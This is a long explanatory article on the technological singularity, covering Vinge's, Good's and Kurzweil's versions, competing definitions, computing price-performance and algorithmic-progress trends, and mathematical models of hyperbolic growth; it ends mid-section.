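# The technological singularity: what the concept claims and what it does not

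## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a projected period in which technology builds on its own advances and improves so fast that human affairs change more than ever before. Most accounts centre on machine intelligence, because once machines can design better machines, the pace of invention no longer depends on how fast people can think. The term came out of science fiction in the 1980s, spread among computer scientists and futurists in the 1990s, and reached a general readership with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

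*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) gives a fairly neutral academic definition: "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. People use the word in different ways, however. Some mean runaway growth in machine intelligence, others a period of rapid change within a long-running trend, and others a limit on what anyone can foresee. Evidence for one of these may not support another.

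### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not smooth. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. At x = 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. A function can also have a singularity without growing toward infinity. The absolute value function, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, is finite everywhere, but mathematicians count the sharp corner in its graph at zero as a singularity because the graph has no definite slope there.

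Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who named the technological singularity, had this looser sense in mind. The notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* explain that the analogy is to a place where some regularity disappears, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

The other half of the metaphor comes from physics. When a massive star collapses into a black hole, the classical equations of gravity give an infinite density at the centre, which physicists call a singularity. In Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "our ability to predict the future would break down" there. The event horizon around the centre is a boundary of finite size that light cannot cross from the inside.

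Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, while Kurzweil prefers the event horizon. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the metaphor refers to the horizon and has nothing to do with a point of infinity, and that seeing past a horizon is difficult rather than impossible. The two images reflect a real disagreement, because the theory itself fails at the centre of a black hole, whereas the horizon only blocks the view, and an outsider with a good theory can still work out a fair amount about the interior.

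### From von Neumann to Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is a single sentence in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician who helped to found modern computing. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He does not date the conversation or make clear which man chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. Both men were mathematicians and would have known this meaning, but Ulam does not say whether the pun was deliberate.

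Ulam's sentence describes a speed-up but does not explain what would cause it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

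Good thought someone would probably build this machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The idea is older than the 1965 paper. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good described the same mechanism in 1959, and Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In a 2001 interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon build minds that surpass their own, and that history would then pass a point as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

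The *Omni* piece was partly a complaint about writing fiction. Vinge wrote that a writer who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress, or else the story's world would be unintelligible. The term's meaning began to change almost at once. A 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, described the Singularity as a time when change comes so fast that people are overwhelmed by trying to keep up. This description is close to Ulam's idea and leaves out the superhuman minds.

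### Vinge's definition and Vinge's dates

Vinge's concept of the singularity centers on superhuman minds. He explained it most fully in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than AI.

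Vinge's essay quotes Ulam's sentence but uses "singularity" differently. Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote, and without it people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Unlike many later definitions, this one rules some futures out. The essay describes a world in which the singularity never arrives. Hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work it depends on. Computers are enormously powerful, but no superhuman intelligence ever emerges. People probably regard the period as a golden age, though it is also the end of progress. Under Vinge's definition, a world without superhuman minds has not reached the singularity, however astonishing its technology would look to someone from 1993.

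Vinge distinguished two forms of superhuman intelligence, a "weak" form, which is a human-like mind running very fast, and a "strong" form, which differs in quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog whose brain has been sped up enormously. The dog could go through centuries of experience in a short time, but Vinge doubted that it would ever have a human thought. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak form.

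Vinge wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge based his prediction on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop described in the essay accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion.

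In a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reaffirmed his forecast window, which ends in 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left. The forecast is modest, since it states only what would surprise one well-informed person and gives no probability. If superhuman minds have not arrived by the end of 2030, the hardware-based timing will have been wrong, but the argument about what such minds would do could still be right.

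Vinge was also less definite about how long the transition would last. In the September 2005 talk, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which might take under 100 hours and have no obvious precursors, from a "soft takeoff", which would take years. He acknowledged that people might still be arguing about when a soft takeoff began and ended.

### Kurzweil's version, and three kinds of curve

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, returned the emphasis to speed. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The book dates it to 2045. Kurzweil attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. He expects people to merge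 with their machines, so the superhuman minds in his version would largely be former humans.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time stays fixed. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and the owner returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

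The chapter also describes a "knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth turns from unnoticeable to explosive. Strictly speaking, there is no such point, because the knee moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. Kurzweil agreed in 2006 that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and based his case on the consequences of growth instead. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, a few thousand scientists cared. When it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, the curve had the same shape but the effect on the world was far greater. Dating Kurzweil's Singularity therefore requires both the curve and a judgment about what level of technology is enough to transform human life.

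Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, increases without limit as it approaches a fixed date. Suppose again that a quantity starts at 1, but that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on. However many doublings there are, they all fit inside ten years. The quantity is 2 at year five, 10 at year nine and 100 about five weeks before the end of year ten. At year ten it has no finite value. This is the 1/x curve again, with the time remaining in place of x. For nearly the whole decade the hyperbola is below the exponential, which reaches 512 at year nine, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last four days.

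A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Suppose one starts at 1, nearly doubles each year at first, and has a ceiling of 100. After four years it reaches about 14, while an exponential that doubles every year reaches 16. After ten years the logistic curve has gone from 56 in year seven to 91, while the exponential has passed 1,000. Lily pads spreading across a lake follow a logistic curve because the size of the lake limits their growth. An observer with only the first four years of slightly noisy data could not tell the two curves apart, and much of the disagreement over the singularity stems from this difficulty.

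### Three schools

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to separate them by sorting the discussion into three schools and giving each a core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007). His "Event Horizon" school is what the table calls the prediction horizon.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
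|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Prediction horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; technology that improves on them will make a future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
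| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims are compatible, and accepting one gives some reason to favor the other two. If change speeds up by feeding on itself, technology will be able to improve on human intelligence sooner than a linear projection would suggest. Smarter minds would then be good at making still smarter minds, adding to the feedback and speeding up change further. A world run by such minds would differ in kind from the present one.

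The schools' strong claims contradict one another. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky pointed out that extrapolating it to 2099, far beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. Under the strong prediction horizon claim, such a forecast is impossible because the forecaster would have to outguess minds greater than any human one. The forecast would also be wrong if the strong intelligence explosion claim were true, because the two-year doubling depends on human engineers, and progress would be much faster once AIs did the engineering.

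The third pair also conflicts. "The machines will keep improving themselves until physics stops them" is a confident prediction about superhuman minds, which the strong prediction horizon rules out.

The example applies to Kurzweil, whose book's epilogue puts the computing power of the civilisation of 2099 at 10^60 calculations per second. In the same sentence, he asks how people with present-day brains could imagine what that civilisation will think and do. He combines the strong claim about curves with a claim about unpredictability that is soft enough to be consistent with it. The strong claim about curves still conflicts with the strong claim about an intelligence explosion.

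Vinge fits less neatly into one school than the table suggests. In his 1993 essay, he uses a hardware trend to date the event, restates Good's runaway argument to explain why progress would then accelerate, and describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". These ideas are compatible because he uses the hardware trend to forecast only up to the arrival of the first superhuman mind. In his 2005 notes, he describes what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable", a much weaker claim than absolute unpredictability. Philosophers and forecasters still argue over how much less knowable it is.

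Yudkowsky also argued that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. Some proposed meanings of the word don't meet this requirement. The FAQ of the Extropians, an early transhumanist movement, defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition, which identifies a point on a graph without giving a reason to care about it.

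### Nine meanings

The Extropian version is still among the nine meanings that Sandberg, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, collected from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The last column of the table below shows whether each meaning could come true without any mind above the human level, which was Vinge's question.

| Meaning | Claim | Possible without superhuman minds? |
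|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Yes |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Yes |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and so produce still more intelligence | No |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | No |
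| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Yes, if rapid change alone is enough |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Yes, in some versions |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Yes |
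| H. Inflexion point | Growth is logistic, and the singularity is the moment when speeding up turns into slowing down | Yes |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in a finite time | Yes, as stated |

Most of the list, then, could happen in the world of Vinge's glut. Two of the entries also conflict. Evidence that technological growth had just passed its peak rate would count against A but support H. So two people can agree that "the singularity" is coming and disagree about whether progress is about to accelerate or level out.

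Sandberg adds that any of these might involve one system, a small group or the whole economy, and might proceed at the speed of computers, hardware development or ordinary history. In Sandberg's reading, even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of the meanings at once. Some critics have concluded that everyone should drop the term.

Infinite progress is the meaning that the mathematical term most naturally suggests, but Sandberg notes that "few, if any, hold this to be plausible". He allows a possible exception for the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory puts an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe. Kurzweil rejects infinite progress outright. Many people have nevertheless assumed from the word that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

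## Which technological trends does the projection extend?

Accelerating change has more data behind it than any other version of the singularity, and most of the data concern the price of computation. Accounts of the trend usually start with Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. In 1965 he noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he forecast 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to the now familiar two years. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and it describes the number of components on a chip rather than the price of computation.

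Hans Moravec dropped both restrictions. In *Mind Children* (1988), he plotted computing power per dollar and extended the trend back to the mechanical calculators of about 1900. Kurzweil did the same in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) with 49 machines, starting from the punched-card equipment used in the 1890 US census. The integrated circuit is the fifth technology on this chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time Kurzweil wrote.

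### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the chart with a feedback loop. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so each improvement helps the next one arrive sooner. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money and talent into it, which speeds up progress further. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, and then a new one takes over and growth continues.

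The essay includes a small model of the loop, in which V is the computing power a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computation also increases exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, so knowledge grows faster than exponentially.

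The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If doubling computing power raised the pace of discovery by only 41 per cent (a square-root relationship), knowledge would grow with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. Kurzweil supports the assumption by arguing that faster computers help engineers design better ones, which is true but doesn't establish how much they help.

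The projection depends most on the step from one computing method to the next. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, including Moore's law, which he expected to end by 2019. But he denies that computation as a whole must level off. *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, describes the long trend as a "cascade of 'S-curves'", with innovation starting a new curve as the old one flattens. This has happened at least four times in the history of computing, which is decent evidence that engineers tend to find a successor but doesn't show that one always exists.

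Kurzweil's most quoted conclusion is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He seems to credit each decade with the rate reached at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800. The larger problem is that progress, unlike calculations per dollar, has no agreed unit.

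### The price of computation since 2001

The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept Kurzweil's chart up to date. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) extends it to 128 years, and its caption gives the total gain in computation per dollar as a factor of 10^21. That is about 70 doublings, or one every 22 months on average.

The chart shows only the machines with the best price-performance of their day, according to the speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk at Stanford. An earlier edition, *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), leaves out everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years, because the lead had passed to graphics processors and then to chips designed for neural networks. Plotting only the leaders is reasonable for showing what the best machine can do for the money, but it makes the changes from one type of chip to the next look smoother than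 they were for anyone who owned the older machines.

The kind of calculation being counted has also changed. A calculation on a neural-network chip is cruder and cheaper than one on a general-purpose processor. Kurzweil's forecast explicitly assumes neural-network calculations from 2000 onward, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that this assumption moves the curve forward by about six years.

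The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the new spending.

Computation is still getting cheaper at about the average pace of the past century, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires. His fit to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about 11 months by the mid-2020s, and a tenfold gain between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year gives a gain of 3.3 times over the same three years. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI averages over all spending on AI chips while Kurzweil tracked the leading machines, and three years is a short time. Still, the 1990s, with their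 one-year doubling time, look more like an unusually fast decade than part of a permanent acceleration.

### Kurzweil's dates

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done" and that human thinking will expand exponentially as a result.

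Getting from a price chart to these dates takes three inferences that people often run together:

- Computation will keep getting cheaper at the historical rate.
- Enough cheap computation will produce human-level ability.
- Human-level ability in machines will transform everything else.

Each could fail while the one before it held, and Kurzweil's record differs among them.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were too optimistic but not absurd. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to match this by 2010, and the American machine Sequoia did so in 2012, at its theoretical peak. He expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top graphics card released in late 2022, cost $1,600, or close to $1,000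 in 2001 dollars. It managed about 3.3 × 10^14 calculations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, a sixtieth of the target. At the current doubling time, closing that gap would take about ten years.

Kurzweil was more careful than many of his readers about whether more computation would produce more ability. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, eventually by scanning it with tiny robots sent through its capillaries. Engineers instead achieved fluent language by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a map of the brain. This was closer to another route he listed. His forecast that computers would read and understand documents by the second decade of the century was only slightly early.

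Forecasts outside computing were much less accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. In the United States that year it was about 79. Computation became cheap, as he predicted, but biological processes, hospital care and drug trials did not speed up with it.

### How early data hide a ceiling

A short calculation shows how closely a logistic curve imitates an exponential before it levels off. Write E for an exponential and K for a ceiling. The logistic curve that starts out growing at the same rate is

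L = E / (1 + E/K)

This rearranges to L = E × (1 − L/K), so the logistic curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1 per cent lower at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and 10 per cent lower at 10 per cent. Estimates of computing price-performance can easily differ by more than that, so the ceiling cannot be detected from the data until growth is well on its way to it.

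The warning time is also short. A logistic curve rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of its ceiling in the time that 6.6 doublings take at its early growth rate, or about 11 years if the doubling time is 1.7 years. Computation per dollar could therefore have risen by a factor of 10^21 and have only a factor of 100 left to rise. The chart would look the same as it does now, so an estimate of the ceiling has to come from physics and engineering.

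Chip clock speeds are an example of one component of a trend reaching its limit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that circuits ran twice as fast with each two-year generation. Engineers lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, so faster chips didn't have to run hotter. Soon afterwards they could not lower it much further without letting too much current leak through switched-off transistors. In 2004 Intel sold a Pentium 4 running at 3.8 gigahertz and cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz version because of the heat. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, whereas doubling every two years would have brought it to about 3,900 gigahertz.

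Chipmakers responded by running many processors in parallel, which suits neural networks. In TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law*, Nvidia's Bill Dally reported that a single graphics processor had become a thousand times as fast at running trained AI models in a decade. He credited smaller transistors with a factor of only about 2.5 and simpler representations of numbers with the largest share, a factor of 16.

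This is good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that engineers find ways around obstacles. But this workaround has its own limit, because a number can't have fewer than one bit. Meanwhile, the original trend has slowed. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) reports that the time between chip generations is increasing, and that the industry's shared roadmap ended a decade ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard to keep.

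### The chart of milestones

Price charts cover computing since 1890. To support the claim that all of history is speeding up, Kurzweil instead uses a chart of milestones in *The Singularity Is Near*, from the origin of life through the first mammals, stone tools and writing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

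The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The list does treat the distant past more coarsely, with a single point for the rise of mammals but separate points for the telephone and the computer. The early entries also follow one branch of the tree of life, from mammals to primates to the genus *Homo*, and a list that followed another branch would include different events.

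Kurzweil's answer is a second chart, already in the 2005 book, that combines 15 independent lists of major events from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These events also fall near a straight line. The chart is a fair reply to the charge that Kurzweil chose events to suit the thesis, but a weaker reply to the worry about perspective, because the compilers were all modern people who knew more about recent centuries than about the Cambrian.

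Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, pointed out that the horizontal axis measures time before the present, so the line always runs toward the date when someone draws it, even with a better list of events. A chronicler in the year 1000 might remember one great event from 10 years earlier, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line that reaches zero in the year 1000. Anyone who remembers fewer events from the more distant past will produce the same chart in any century. Kelly redrew Kurzweil's chart for earlier dates and got a singularity at each one.

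The axes of Kurzweil's milestone chart create another problem. Kurzweil argues that progress is exponential, but if the gap between events shrinks in proportion to the time remaining before some date, growth is hyperbolic. Taken at face value, the chart supports a stronger claim than his and puts the singularity at the time the chart was drawn rather than in 2045.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had gathered many of the lists Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. An S-curve fitted the milestones about as well as an exponential did. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Modis tested the exponential and calculated that it required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. He added that some of the milestones it predicted were already overdue. A list would need very generous criteria to include more milestones from 2025 than from the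 century that produced antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the computer. Historians recognise some milestones late, so the count for 2025 could rise, but it is unlikely to exceed the twentieth century's.

### The trend in AI itself

Kurzweil's chart measures hardware, but a second trend in AI has recently moved faster. Developers need less and less computation to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured this trend by first putting different tests on a common scale, since most AI tests are useful only for a year or two before models go from all failing them to all passing. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to fit one number for each model's capability and one for each test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

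On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's Llama. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ only in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra computation adds. The researchers attributed the rest of the best models' gains to algorithms, meaning all improvements in method and data. They found that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

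The estimates are very uncertain. The three families give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, with a full range from no improvement to 50 times. Other methods widen the range, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for matching a level of ability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

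At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains amount to a little under twofold a year. They tested only small models, and only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They think much of the value of better designs was in making very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show.

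If the sixfold figure is about right, better algorithms now contribute far more than cheaper chips. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, and each unit of computation accomplishes six times as much. The combined gain is about nine times a year, but a chart of calculations per dollar shows only the 1.5-fold part.

It is harder to say whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the growth is a straight line. But when they convert the scale into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, the same data show a doubling every four or five months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that without one the word "exponential" describes the scale as much as the capability. Claims about changes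 of speed on a single scale are somewhat safer. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in pace around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published internal figures comparing models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the central comparison, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement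 learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for its successes.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, well below outside estimates. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. The disclosure makes it harder to credit recent progress to computation alone. It does little to narrow the range between 1.1 and 300, because it gives an upper limit for a group of models and no yearly rate.

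## Can growth in technology reach infinity, and does anyone say it will?

An exponential trend never reaches infinity. If computation per dollar doubled every 1.7 years for a million years, it would still be finite. Some models of self-improving technology do reach infinity on a definite date, but nearly everyone who builds them expects the real process to diverge from the model before then. The models are still useful because they show what a feedback loop needs to produce runaway growth and how much of that result comes from the modeller's choice of equation.

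### The growth equation

Most of these models are variations on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of technology, which a modeller might measure as computing speed, the efficiency of AI software or AI capability. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, since each doubling of A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r.

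If r is exactly 1, the speed of progress doubles whenever A doubles. The percentage growth rate then stays the same, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and growth eventually falls behind every exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth. A passes every finite value before the date

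t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

where A0 is the level at the start.

If A0 is 1, k is 0.5 per year and r is 1.2, then t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10 years. The first doubling takes about 1.3 years, and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same level and speed.

| r | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to a billionfold gain | Infinite at |
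|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29.8 | 148 | 621 | Never |
| 1 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 41.4 | Never |
| 1.2 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 9.8 | Year 10 |

The date is very sensitive to r. It moves out to year 20 when r is 1.1, and to year 200 when r is 1.01. Someone who knew only that r lay between 1 and 1.2 could put the infinity anywhere from year 10 to never. Moravec (2003) notes in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that as the exponent falls toward 1, the singularity recedes into the future "but never actually goes away" until the exponent reaches 1.

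Economists usually put r below 1 for human research, because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. AI could raise this exponent, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the number of researchers, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and A is the efficiency of its software, a fixed stock of chips runs a number of AI researchers proportional to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. For example, it would be 1.2 if λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, though researchers dispute the real values. Ord points out that this is, strictly speaking, an explosion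 of labour, since the model adds researchers without making them smarter.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published the first model of this kind in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, engineers double computing speed every two years until AI takes over their work. The next doubling also takes two years, but it makes the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the one after it takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, so the researchers would finish infinitely many doublings within that period. This can't be taken literally, because the twentieth doubling would have to be complete in two minutes and the thirtieth in about a tenth of a second, including the manufacture of the new chips.

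The model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, includes spending on AI. It starts when machines equal in ability to the whole community of computer scientists have become affordable. Spending on AI enlarges that community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing power faster. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. If annual spending could buy machines equal to the entire human community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, they take 11.11 years. With a hundredth, they take 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long because the machines soon become so cheap.

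Solomonoff did not believe growth would reach infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He called infinity "a bit high", but thought a hundredfold growth of the community within the 11 years very likely. He also identified the assumption most likely to fail, which was that the price of computation would keep falling. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would find more.

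Moravec tried several versions of the loop in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed. Under that assumption, computing speed follows Moore's law if people add knowledge at a steady rate, and reaches a singularity if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec called his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect.

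So Moravec weakened the assumption. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity, but the singularity returns if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. He got the square from two modest assumptions, that more knowledge makes each computer proportionally faster and that it makes computers proportionally more numerous. Total computing power is speed times number, so it grows as the square of knowledge.

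### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Moravec's notes left a gap between growth that is merely exponential and growth that reaches infinity. Ord maps this gap by replacing kA^r with any function f(A). Each small step upward takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed at that height. Adding up all the steps from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

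A has a singularity if this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero throughout. Super-exponential growth requires only that the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rise without limit. With a power law, any r above 1 satisfies both conditions, which is why modellers have often treated them as the same.

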